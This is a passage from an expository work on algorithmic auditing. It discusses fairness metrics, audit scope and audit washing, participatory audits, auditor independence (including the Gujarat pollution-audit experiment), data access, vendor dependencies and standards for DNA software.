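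Narayanan takes no side on whether such detention is legitimate, but cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that tested the question. They asked respondents to choose between being the victim of a particular crime and spending a given time in jail. They concluded that most people dread jail so much that detention is justified only for defendants who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify these defendants. The result depends on how well respondents can imagine jail, but it gives auditors a standard that would apply even in a country with no racial disparities.

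Hiring tools raise a similar problem. Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors check whether its machine-learning tool predicts job performance. When outsiders tested Retorio, which scores applicants' videos, adding a bookshelf to the background of a video raised its score considerably. Narayanan argues that a tool like this would demean all the candidates even if it selected men and women at the same rate, because their prospects would depend on working out what earns a high score from a machine. Employers mostly use such tools to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire software engineers. An impact ratio doesn't reflect this difference between jobs because it compares people who applied for the same kind of job.

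An accuracy test would expose a hiring tool that gives candidates higher scores for having a bookshelf in view, so part of this criticism needs no new kind of audit. To find out whether the tools demean people, an auditor would have to ask the candidates. Some may prefer being assessed through a computer game to being interviewed by someone who dislikes their accent.

### Equal accuracy and unjust purposes

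In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. The systems were very accurate for lighter-skinned men and much less accurate for darker-skinned women. Geiger, Tandon and colleagues recount in *Making Algorithms Public* (2024) that Microsoft and IBM accepted the results and promised to improve. Two years later, a follow-up audit found no significant differences by sex or skin colour in the three systems.

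Few audits have led to such a clear correction. But opponents of police surveillance pointed out that the police use face recognition disproportionately in minority neighbourhoods, where better accuracy could simply make surveillance of the same people more effective. The published FAQ for Buolamwini and Gebru's project also warned that people could abuse even flawless technology, and said that citizens should have a chance to decide whether to use it.

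Equal accuracy does not justify a system's purpose, but measuring accuracy can still be useful. Geiger and colleagues credit the audit with giving Buolamwini and Gebru a platform for much broader criticism. Buolamwini testified before Congress and later called on the US tax authority to stop using facial recognition.

Some disputes are about how much an organisation owes to people whom others have wronged. In 2016 Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency, and an investigation found that the service reached white residents at more than twice the rate of Black residents. An auditor can measure this gap, but Narayanan argues that no fairness formula can determine how far a retailer should compensate for a country's history of segregation, and that the public has to decide this through democratic politics.

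### The choice of scope

Geiger and colleagues compare an audit to an investigation of a coin toss. An auditor could check whether the coin is weighted or whether the person tossing it cheats. Both checks might find nothing wrong even if a coin toss is an indefensible way to make the decision. Whoever sets the scope of an audit therefore also decides which complaints it can confirm.

Pymetrics sells computer games that are supposed to measure traits such as generosity. An employer's best current staff play the games, and the software identifies applicants who play similarly. The computer scientist Christo Wilson and colleagues audited the product and published their findings in 2021. They had access to source code and internal data, and could publish the contract and budget. The product passed their checks, which included whether Pymetrics applied the four-fifths rule correctly and avoided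 feeding demographic data directly into its models.

The agreed scope did not cover whether it was reasonable to judge applicants by these games. The audit also did not examine combined groups such as Black women. Wilson and colleagues argued that the relevant regulators did not recognise such groups, and that applying the rule to these groups could make the models less accurate. Geiger and colleagues replied that New York City and several other jurisdictions explicitly prohibit discrimination against combined groups. Pymetrics later advertised that third parties had audited its product, although its own staff had helped set the scope and co-authored the paper.

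Every audit leaves something out, so a narrow scope is not evidence of bad faith. Wilson and colleagues also disclosed the scope of theirs. The advertising was more misleading than the audit. A law could reduce this problem with little added burden by requiring anyone who publishes a passing result to state which questions the audit excluded and who excluded them.

A vendor can also limit an audit's scope by withholding data. ShotSpotter sells microphones that alert the police to sounds like gunshots. It offered the ACLU a confidential review of its source code but none of its data, and the ACLU declined. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, examined police records covering 21 months and found that 86% of responses to alerts ended with no report of a crime. In a study commissioned by ShotSpotter, analysts replied that a gun might have been fired even when officers filed no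 report. That is a fair point about accuracy, but it does not address residents' complaint that the police install the microphones mainly in poor and minority neighbourhoods.

### Whether audits entrench the systems they certify

The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, argues that audits can strengthen the technology industry's position. Companies can treat an audit as a routine business expense, present the result as proof of responsibility, and avoid stricter measures such as bans. Critics call it "audit washing" when an organisation uses a weak or narrow audit to make a system look accountable.

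There is good evidence that companies prefer audits and voluntary standards to binding rules. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce opposed Colorado's presumption of influence. He told a congressional hearing in 2022 that prescriptive regulation was premature and that the Chamber supported voluntary frameworks. Microsoft, Google, IBM and others have published their own auditing tools. According to Narayanan, hiring vendors got considerable publicity from bias audits while avoiding any scrutiny of whether their products worked.

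It is much harder to show that governments would have adopted stricter rules without audits, and Narayanan concedes that the claim is difficult to test. The aftermath of ProPublica's COMPAS investigation gives the claim some support. Geiger and colleagues report that the investigation inspired far more computer science research on fairness measures than efforts to hold anyone accountable, and COMPAS remained in widespread use. But Amazon abandoned a résumé screener after finding that it was biased against women, and a British police force changed a risk tool because of concern that it flagged too many people from poorer areas. Narayanan says that such corrections would not have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it.

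The AI Now Institute looks more favourably on inspections in which regulators test for a specific breach of the law, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel website Trivago's algorithms. In these cases the law sets the standard, so the company has less room to choose an easy one.

### Causes outside the model

Another criticism is that disparities arise from institutions and relationships that an audit of the model does not cover. Ben Green made this argument about COMPAS in 2020. According to Geiger and colleagues, Green saw the conflict between fairness measures as a disagreement about criminal justice, including whether arrest records reflect crime or biased policing. The AI Now Institute cites Anna Lauren Hoffmann's work on the limits of antidiscrimination thinking and notes that discrimination law has influenced how computer scientists define fairness.

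Some recent technical work tries to measure such causes. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that auditors should stop treating people as isolated data points, because many systems rank people against one another or direct attention through a network. For example, a navigation app might shorten every driver's journey while diverting customers away from one neighbourhood's shops. An auditor who examines only individual recommendations would find nothing wrong.

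Ferrara also shows that a model can select two groups at equal rates while scoring them by different rules. Suppose a hiring model gives only women five extra points for a teaching qualification and only men five extra points for military service. If equal numbers benefit, the selection rates may match even though a man and a woman with identical records can get different scores. Ferrara proposes a test that calculates how much each input contributed to each person's score, then trains a second model to predict the person's group from those contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model's scoring depends on group membership. The dependence may be indirect, for example because one group has more formal education, so someone still has to judge whether it is justified.

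By "structure", Ferrara mostly means networks, rankings and comparisons. This work therefore makes part of the structural criticism measurable, but it barely addresses who owns a system or who can shut it down. Vendors can also use the criticism as an excuse, blaming unequal schools for disparities that they could have reduced themselves. Employers can often act on causes outside the model too. Narayanan notes that a company can reach out to underrepresented applicants without changing its software.

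### Checks on power

These criticisms help an auditor only if they lead to questions that evidence can answer. *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* (Rakova and Dobbe, 2023) borrows three recommendations from the environmental justice movement, which campaigns against pollution in marginalised communities. Rakova and Dobbe want audits to accept more kinds of evidence and share the results more widely, to give people meaningful access to redress, and to assess a system's effects where people experience them. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) uses a worksheet with questions such as "Who decided this problem needs solving?" Together with Narayanan's criticisms, these proposals suggest six checks.

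| Check | Evidence to collect | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the system, and who can stop it? | Minutes, purchasing records, termination clauses | No named person has authority to suspend it |
| What did it replace? | Errors, delays and costs under the old process | Nobody measured the old process |
| Who bears the errors? | Number of people wronged, and their losses of money and time | The deployer counts only its own savings |
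| Who does the work of an appeal? | Hours, documents and fees needed to contest a result | People must disprove a score that nobody explains |
| Can people contest or refuse? | Appeal outcomes, waiting times, trial requests for a human process | Refusing means losing the job or benefit |
| Did anyone consider not using it? | Options papers, costs of alternatives | The deployer compared only rival products |

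The AI Now Institute, which wants audits to look beyond technical measures, admits that broader approaches tend to have poorly specified benchmarks. An auditor could not reliably certify that a system "distributes power fairly", for example. Most of the checks in the table avoid this problem because they concern facts, such as whether anyone can suspend the system or how long an appeal takes. A law could set minimum standards for a few of them, for instance that a benefit continues until an appeal has been decided, and require deployers to publish the results of the rest.

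Formal rights can also be weaker in practice than on paper. Rakova and Dobbe cite work by Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who warn that the institutions responsible for settling disputes are often poorly equipped to do so. An appeal is little help to a tenant facing eviction if the tribunal takes a year to hear it. The auditor should therefore follow some real appeals from start to finish.

Enforcement is a more serious problem. Rakova and Dobbe report on a survey of 189 people who led algorithmic audits or did closely related work. The biggest challenges were a lack of organisational support for audits and a lack of power to enforce them. Broader checks would probably make both worse, because they give an organisation more to lose by cooperating. Narayanan adds that deployers resist rights to an explanation and an appeal because these require staff, and they often bought the software to save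 on staff.

### A welfare-fraud score that passes every group test

Suppose a benefits office has 100,000 claimants, split equally between groups E and F, and 1,000 people in each group are committing fraud. The office's new score flags 2,500 people in each group, of whom 600 are committing fraud and 1,900 are honest. Staff also treat the two groups alike. The impact ratio is 1 because the score flags both groups at the same rate. In each group, 24% of flagged people are committing fraud, and the score misses 40% of fraudsters and flags 3.9% of honest claimants. These measures do not conflict because the groups have equal base rates of fraud.

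An auditor who applied the six checks might find the following. The finance ministry asked for the system to save money, and only the ministry can suspend it. The score replaced caseworkers' referrals, which had led to 2,000 investigations a year and uncovered 400 frauds. The office used to keep paying people during an investigation, but now it stops payments as soon as the software flags someone and resumes them only when that person has proved their eligibility.

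The score wrongly flags 3,800 people. If each spends five hours gathering documents, they lose a total of 19,000 hours, which the office does not record in its accounts. If a fifth of them miss the deadline, 760 honest claimants lose their benefits, 380 in each group. The office's letter does not tell flagged claimants which record triggered the flag, so they cannot easily correct a mistake. Claimants can refuse to be scored only by giving up their claim. Before buying the system, the office compared two vendors but did not consider random checks or clearer forms.

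The office could act on all of these findings without changing the software. It could keep paying people until it had evidence of fraud, and tell them which record had caused concern. Some fraudsters would collect money for longer, but far fewer honest people would go without. The office could also ask whether the money spent on prediction would do more good elsewhere. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, a welfare programme achieves more by helping additional people than by predicting more accurately who needs help most.

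The example is invented, but some real systems also lack safeguards. Narayanan describes this as particularly common in systems that accuse people of welfare fraud, often based on flawed data. The use of such a system in the Netherlands in the 2010s led to a scandal over which the prime minister and the entire cabinet resigned.

### Using a score to harm fewer people

The benefits office could also use the same score to investigate fewer people than its caseworkers did. For example, it could raise the cut-off so that the software flagged only 800 claimants, half of whom were committing fraud.

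| | Caseworkers' referrals | Score with a low cut-off | Score with a high cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| People investigated | 2,000 | 5,000 | 800 |
| Frauds found | 400 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Honest people investigated | 1,600 | 3,800 | 400 |
| Honest people investigated per fraud found | 4 | 3.2 | 1 |

With the low cut-off, the score is more precise than the caseworkers, but the office investigates more than twice as many honest people. With the high cut-off, the office finds as much fraud as before and investigates 1,200 fewer honest people.

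*Abolition by Algorithm*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, proposes the equivalent of the high cut-off for American prisons and policing. Governments would release the prisoners with the lowest predicted risk first and stop when further releases would increase crime. The article argues that judging such a policy by standard fairness measures can lead to the wrong conclusion. In its example, a country whose population is 12% Black has a million prisoners, 33% of them Black. A new policy cuts the number to 100,000 without increasing crime, but 40% of the remaining prisoners are Black.

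Judged by the racial composition of its prisons, the country has become less fair. But far fewer Black people are in prison because of a racial disparity. The article measures this change as "bias-impact":

bias-impact = [(*A*₁ − *F*₁) − (*A*₂ − *F*₂)] / (*A*₁ − *F*₁)

*A* is the number of Black prisoners, and *F* is the number there would be if imprisonment matched each group's share of the population. The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the old and new policies. The excess is 330,000 − 120,000 = 210,000 people under the old policy and 40,000 − 12,000 = 28,000 under the new one, so bias-impact is 87%.

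The argument exposes a weakness in ratios, which ignore how many people a system harms. But bias-impact can hide a change in the prison population's racial composition. If the Black share of prisoners had stayed at 33%, the excess under the new policy would have been 21,000. That change therefore accounts for 7,000 of the 28,000 excess, which an auditor who reported only the 87% would conceal. It would be better to publish the excess and the ratio together.

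*Abolition by Algorithm* relies partly on a 2018 simulation in which an algorithm reduced pretrial jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. It is unclear whether governments would achieve such reductions, since Virginia's sentencing scores did not reduce overall incarceration. The article blames the design of existing policies, which seldom aim to reduce imprisonment and leave officials free to disregard the algorithm. That may be right, but a binding policy would give great power to whoever sets the cut-off. After the next rise in crime, officials could use the same score to imprison more people, so it matters who can change the cut-off and whether the public would find out.

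The article also argues that a system should be compared with biased human decision-makers, since no perfectly fair alternative exists. This is a strong reason to examine what the system replaced, but there are other alternatives to consider. A benefits office can compare its score with simpler forms as well as with caseworkers' referrals.

### Participatory audits in 2026

In a participatory audit, affected people help choose the questions, gather the evidence or judge the results. Supporters expect these people to notice harms that experts miss. Three 2026 studies give this some support, though none audited a deployed decision-support system.

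*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with a standard measure, using search. The study recruited 21 people, 17 of them under 35, through a university campus in Glasgow. In three two-and-a-half-hour workshops, participants searched Wikipedia with two ranking systems, one that matched keywords and one that used a neural network to interpret the meaning of a search. For the search "famous doctor", the keyword system scored 0.09 on a common measure of relevance and the neural system scored 1, the maximum.

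Participants also thought the neural system's results were more relevant. But they noticed that the people listed were mostly European, and asked whether they were all dead and all men. The relevance measure doesn't account for this. They also asked where the information came from and how to report a bad result. One participant said the researchers' filters were like tape over a problem that had occurred much earlier. Recruiters who work from ranked lists of applicants could have similar blind spots.

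The same workshops revealed a weakness of participatory audits. The researchers took an irrelevant biography that ranked 17th for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller, and moved it into the top five by adding words including "relevant" and "true" to its title and summary. Participants accepted the ranking as genuine until the facilitators prompted them several times to look more closely, apparently because they had come to trust the neural system in the earlier tasks. They could explain what they valued in a search engine, but they were poor at detecting manipulation, which a technical auditor might have caught by comparing the results before and after the change.

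Local knowledge mattered more in Hawai‘i, where public schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two elementary schools on O‘ahu. The educators discussed real outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini, then sketched tools for auditing them. They identified five problems: factual errors, superficial references to Hawaiian culture, Western accounts of history, a lack of diversity, and the treatment of Hawaiian culture as a thing of the past.

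One output was a maths puzzle about picking pineapples, written for ten-year-olds in Honolulu. Educators associated pineapples with the islands' colonisation and suggested taro instead, though an outsider might have thought the puzzle suited its audience. Another educator had noticed ChatGPT confusing two traditional stories about Maui, which mattered because state standards require pupils to learn such stories. Ordinary tools only identify a source, but the educators also wanted tools that trace its genealogy, a central concern in Hawaiian practice.

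Pranav and colleagues ran a 90-minute workshop at an AI conference in which 16 queer people examined four hypothetical systems: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a chatbot that sells advertisements based on users' disclosures, software that removes sexually explicit images, and a scheme in which low-paid workers label hateful content. Groups of four spent half an hour listing harms and tracing each to a stage of development. All four groups traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. The group examining image removal, for example, asked who had defined "sexually explicit" and whose norms the definition reflected. An auditor who tested only how consistently the software applied the definition would not examine whose norms it reflected.

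These findings are suggestive at best. Every group followed the same stages on the worksheet, which may explain why the groups agreed. The participants worked in AI or related policy, so the findings do not show what people without that background would notice. Pranav and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not compare the workshop with a conventional audit, and so cannot show that experts would have missed these harms.

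In an older case, Twitter held a public competition to find flaws in its image-cropping software after a widely shared complaint that the software cut out Black faces. According to Geiger and colleagues, entrants found similar problems with pictures of elderly and disabled people and with images containing Arabic script.

### Cosmetic participation and the cost to communities

The AI Now Institute warns that participation can become a box-ticking exercise that people mistake for democratic control. In all three 2026 studies, researchers chose the systems and designed the tasks, and no participant could make a developer change anything. That is reasonable for research, but a company could run the same workshop and advertise its product as community-audited. To check for this, an auditor can ask whether participants chose any of the questions, whether they could publish a dissenting view, whether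 the audited organization had to respond, and whether any decision changed as a result. Drivers who audit ride-hailing companies themselves, for example, can choose their own questions.

Participation also takes time from people who may have little to spare. Rezk and colleagues paid participants £40 for two and a half hours, and Zhao and colleagues gave a $40 gift card for one hour, but many communities receive nothing. The AI Now Institute objects that both technical and broader audits place much of the burden on researchers and harmed communities, although the companies have far more money. A law could require the auditee to pay participants through a fund that it does not control.

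The burden can also be emotional. Keyes and Austin, in *Feeling fixes*, describe an audit of a dataset containing more than a million images of 38 transgender people. Researchers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington had taken the images from YouTube videos about hormone therapy in order to help facial recognition systems track people as their faces changed. The lead researcher told journalists that the team had shared only links to the videos and had stopped doing so in 2014. Emails that Keyes and Austin obtained under a public records law showed that sharing had continued, and the full video files were still online without a password in April 2021. The team had approved 16 requests for the data from 15 institutions in seven countries.

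Keyes and Austin, who are both transgender, describe feeling rage, horror and helplessness during the work, along with moments of solidarity. They managed to contact seven of the people in the videos, and none replied. A statistical audit of the dataset's accuracy could have avoided most of this distress, but it would not have revealed that the team had misled journalists or that people had never consented.

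Proposals for internal audits usually assume that one organisation holds all the records an auditor needs. In Keyes and Austin's audit, the university's ethics board had no record of the project, most of its emails from before 2014 were missing, and most of the researchers who had reused the data did not answer questions. Keyes and Austin conclude that audits, as currently conceived, are "toothless" because they place duties only on the auditor and not on the other organisations that hold the evidence. Their audit was external, so it does not show how a company's staff would have fared. An internal team might find its employer's files more easily, but it would have no more power over a university in another country. Keyes and Austin also expect that it would be under pressure to hide its anger.

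## Who audits, who pays and what auditors can see

Even a well-designed audit depends on who hires the auditor, what data the auditor can see, and whether the findings are published. Under New York City's hiring law, the employer chooses and pays the auditor, negotiates with the vendor over data, and posts the summary on its own website, so it can influence the result at each step without asking anyone to lie.

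### Choosing and paying the auditor

The law requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the tool. *Auditing Work*, whose interviews date from the second half of 2023, found that people in the industry interpreted this requirement very differently. Many auditors worked for companies they already had a relationship with. Some employers audited themselves, reasoning that another department of the same company counted as independent.

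The EU's Digital Services Act has stricter formal requirements for audit firms, which must have proven expertise and no conflicts of interest. But according to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), online platforms still choose their own audit firms, and a firm can keep the same client for up to ten years in a row.

Letting employers choose their auditors can bias the published results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a competent auditor has an even chance of passing a borderline tool, depending on judgements about which data to include. An employer that hires one auditor gets a pass half the time. If it hires three who judge independently and publishes only the best report, it gets a pass 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). Few employers would pay for three audits, but an employer can get a similar effect over several years by keeping lenient auditors and dropping strict ones.

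The fee gives auditors a reason to be lenient, and selling other services to the same client can strengthen that reason. Two interviewees in *Auditing Work* said broader advice on responsible AI paid better than help with the audit itself. In US financial auditing, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Some of the New York auditors saw no conflict in auditing and advising the same client. One argued that clients needed help with their data before anyone could audit them properly. That may be true, but a separate firm could provide that help.

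Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, look for lessons in how other industries organise audits. They cite some research suggesting that auditors who hope to sell other services produce more favourable audits, but also a study of expert reports for takeover targets that found no loss of quality. They conclude that auditees should ideally neither select auditors nor pay them directly.

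Banning auditors from holding financial stakes in the companies they audit would not make them independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the developers of the most advanced AI models, points out that an auditor without a stake may still believe that future work or access depends on favourable findings. It also warns that excluding every expert with industry ties could leave too few auditors.

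### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a scheme created by the state's High Court has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired a certified firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams needed science or engineering degrees and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for false reports.

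These safeguards worked badly. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a treatment group, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The treatment had four parts:

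- Random assignment. The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Central payment. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever the report said.
- Back-checks. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Pay for accuracy. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

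Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the control group without warning their auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
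| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29 points | 5 points |

The treatment cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the control group, the false readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors reported soot and dust from boilers at 75% to 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, but back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range. A reading just below the limit looks plausible and attracts less attention than an excellent one.

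Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four parts, because they introduced most of them together. Reported pollution jumped in the treatment group when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this part helped, but they had not randomised its timing.

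About six months after the last audits, plants in the treatment group also had average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few control plants had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduced the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

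### What a private scheme could copy

An association of employers, a large software buyer or a certification body could try to run audits in the same way without a regulator.

| Feature | How it worked in Gujarat | Private version |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The regulator notified plants of the new rules | Members agree to accept an assigned auditor, but can leave |
| Central payment | Researchers raised the money for the study | Members pay a levy into a pool |
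| Back-checks | Colleges repeated the measurements | Contracts give a second auditor access |
| Pay for accuracy | A formula compared audits with back-checks | The same formula |
| Duty to have an audit | The regulator could close a plant that refused | None for non-members |
| Consequences of a bad result | Fines, closure or loss of electricity and water | Loss of a certificate or of customers |

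A private scheme could copy the first four features, so it could probably produce more honest reports about its members. Recruiting the organisations with the worst systems would be harder, because they have the most to lose from an honest audit. Even the regulator had trouble with participation, as about 30% of the plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year, and the treatment made no clear difference.

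The fall in emissions depended more on the state. Duflo and colleagues expected plants to clean up only if an honest report would cost them more than the clean-up. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. The plants that cut their pollution were mostly those that faced the harshest penalties. A private scheme would need some other consequence that its members feared as much.

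Back-checking hiring software also differs from back-checking factory chimneys. A second auditor can easily recalculate an impact ratio from the same spreadsheet, but this will not reveal whether someone left out inconvenient records. A useful back-check would have to draw its own sample from the employer's or vendor's systems. Because auditors need time to understand a complicated system, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them to it for longer than a year. They also warn that back-checkers could eventually collude with the auditors.

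### What different kinds of access reveal

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that New York City's rules largely leave it to the auditor to decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Calculating the required impact ratios takes only a count of selected and rejected applicants in each group, so an auditor can comply without seeing the tool, but would need more access to answer other questions.

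| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can learn | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of outcomes by group | Selection rates, and error rates if outcomes are known | Causes, and whether the counts are right |
| Permission to submit test cases | Whether changing a trait changes the score | How real applicants fare |
| Individual records with the tool's outputs | How similar people fare, at any cut-off and in combined groups | Why the tool gave those scores |
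| Code, model and training data | What the tool predicts and how each input matters | How staff use the score |
| Internal documents and interviews | Purpose, known faults and local settings | Actual performance, unless someone measured it |

*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) examines how often poor data would mislead an auditor who only wants to compare two groups. The researchers trained one model to predict reoffending, using records of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and another to predict public health insurance coverage, using records of 221,702 low-income New Yorkers. They audited each model with good data, then repeatedly with worse data, and compared the results.

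Group counts were usually enough for this simple task. They remained reliable even with random noise added to protect individuals' privacy, unless the noise was very strong or the sample small. Privacy is therefore a weak reason for a company to refuse to publish these counts. But the simulation assumed that the auditee had counted honestly, and an auditor who receives only totals cannot check this.

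Individual records allow a much more detailed audit, but they misled the simulated auditors in several ways:

- Small samples. In one case, the parole model was actually harsher on Black people by seven percentage points. With 1,000 records, more than 10% of the samples showed it to be harsher on white people, and with 500 records, 25% did.
- Missing inputs. When an important input was missing, large disparities looked smaller or disappeared. An auditor who doesn't know the tool's full list of inputs may not notice.
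- Uneven gaps. When values were missing only for the disadvantaged group, the audit exaggerated small disparities and understated large ones.
- Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. These consistently understated disparities, and one method suggested that the groups fared equally whatever the truth.

The last result matters because synthetic data look like an ideal compromise, giving the auditor detailed records without revealing anyone's personal information. Zaccour and colleagues advise against using synthetic data to compare groups, though they report that the consulting firm Deloitte and the non-profit Algorithm Audit have both presented it as a viable audit tool.

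The researchers also simulated an auditor who had real records but no access to the tool or its outputs, so the auditor trained a copy of the tool. This worked about as well as having the outputs, but for the parole model it would have taken about 160% more data. The simulated auditor also knew the model's type and settings, which a company that refuses access is unlikely to reveal.

### The employer has the duty and the vendor has the data

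An employer that wants a thorough audit may be unable to get one. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) points out that New York City's law lets vendors refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. Job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed may also hold applicant data that an auditor needs but have no obligation to share it.

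One auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* called vendors "one of the biggest obstacles" to compliance and described having to be aggressive to get their data. Two others said non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access. A large customer may be able to threaten to leave, but a small firm that leases a standard product has much less bargaining power.

Employers' data were often poor too. Some clients did not record applicants' sex or ethnicity because the information was sensitive, then argued their tools could not be biased. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is. The city's rules prohibit auditors from inferring demographic data, but the interviewees said some still guessed race and sex from names. These practices help explain the gaps that Gerchick and colleagues found in published audits.

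Even full cooperation might not solve the problem, because hiring systems often combine software from several vendors. Suppose one vendor's program extracts work histories from résumés and leaves the dates blank when someone has taken a career break. Another vendor's model ranks the applicants and treats blank dates as no experience. Parents who took time off end up at the bottom of the employer's list, even though the ranking model may perform well when its vendor tests it on complete records, and the first program does not rank anyone. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single company can see enough of such a system to audit it, and recommend testing the whole system as the employer uses it.

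A law could at least make vendors responsible for what they control. For example, it could bar a vendor from selling a covered tool in the city unless it gave its customers' auditors the tool's outputs and a list of its inputs. Private buyers could demand the same terms in their contracts. Applicants and workers can sometimes use privacy rights to obtain their own records, but these records rarely give an auditor a complete sample.

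### Criterion audits

Two competent auditors can examine the same system and disagree because they applied different tests. One New York auditor said the rules on selecting data were so loose that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor does. Some prepared clients for an audit, some carried it out, some recommended changes afterwards and some certified other people's audits. Two rejected the title of auditor because they thought auditors should not give advice.

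Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, propose a stricter model, which they call a criterion audit. All six authors were affiliated with BABL AI, the firm that audited Eightfold, so they had both practical experience and a commercial interest. In a criterion audit, an independent auditor decides whether a system meets each of a set of requirements drawn from a law or other standard. Each requirement must be specific enough for the auditor to give a clear answer from the available evidence. The model has four main features:

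1. The criteria are standardised and public.
2. The audit measures compliance with a stated set of rules, such as a law.
3. Auditors have standard training and accreditation, and follow professional rules.
4. The public can see at least some of the results.

Much of this model comes from financial auditing, where investors can rely on a company's accounts because an outsider has checked them against known rules. An audit that ends in a pass or fail is also easier to act on than an open-ended list of risks. But such an audit is only as strict as the law it applies, and New York City's law sets no minimum impact ratio.

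The client may pay the auditor under this model if there are strong safeguards against conflicts of interest. The auditor can test the system directly or check tests that the client has run. Lam and colleagues generally prefer the second method. It costs less, and they argue that auditors who run the tests may find it hard to judge their own work impartially.

That concern is reasonable, but the Gujarat results favor direct testing. New measurements exposed the false readings there, whereas a review of the auditors' paperwork would probably have found figures just inside the limit. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that direct testing may offer better protection against rubber-stamping. An auditor could combine the methods by checking the client's documents and repeating a random sample of its tests.

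### DNA software that met the standard

Publishing a standard does not guarantee useful audits. American crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse DNA from crime scenes, especially samples that contain DNA from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of one million means the DNA evidence is a million times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if they did not. The makers of STRmix, a leading product, said in March 2025 that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

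The software is less reliable for some samples, such as those with many contributors or very little DNA. A laboratory must therefore test the software on its own equipment before using it, and establish which samples it works acceptably for. A national standard, ASB 018, has set requirements for these tests since 2020.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats the tests as audits and examines five public reports. All five could count as compliant, but they fell short of the standard's own goals at every stage, from the choice of scope to the final report. Tests under the standard are meant to cover the whole process, including the people who run it, but the laboratories mostly measured the software's performance. Laboratories are also meant to restrict the software's use where it fails, but they avoided describing errors as failures and set no limits on its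 use. Their reports also left out details an outsider would need to check their claims.

The standard's wording allowed this. It leaves important terms undefined, and it requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain matters, which they can do with little or no testing. For instance, it requires them to "consider" the number of contributors. A clearer version would require them to test a minimum number of samples with two, three, four and five contributors, and to stop using the software above the number of contributors at which errors exceeded a stated rate.

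These omissions can affect trials. In at least two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the sample fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. A judge cannot make that comparison if the laboratory never set a limit. In another case, the court treated compliance with standards as a reason to admit the evidence. The five reports show that a judge should not treat compliance as proof of reliability, though they do not show that the software gave a wrong answer in any case.

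Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do what, the minimum tests, and how test results lead to limits on use. They also want people other than the standards' users to help write them, because users tend to prefer flexibility. Defence lawyers could help write standards for DNA software, and job applicants and disability groups could help write those for hiring software.

### Audit washing

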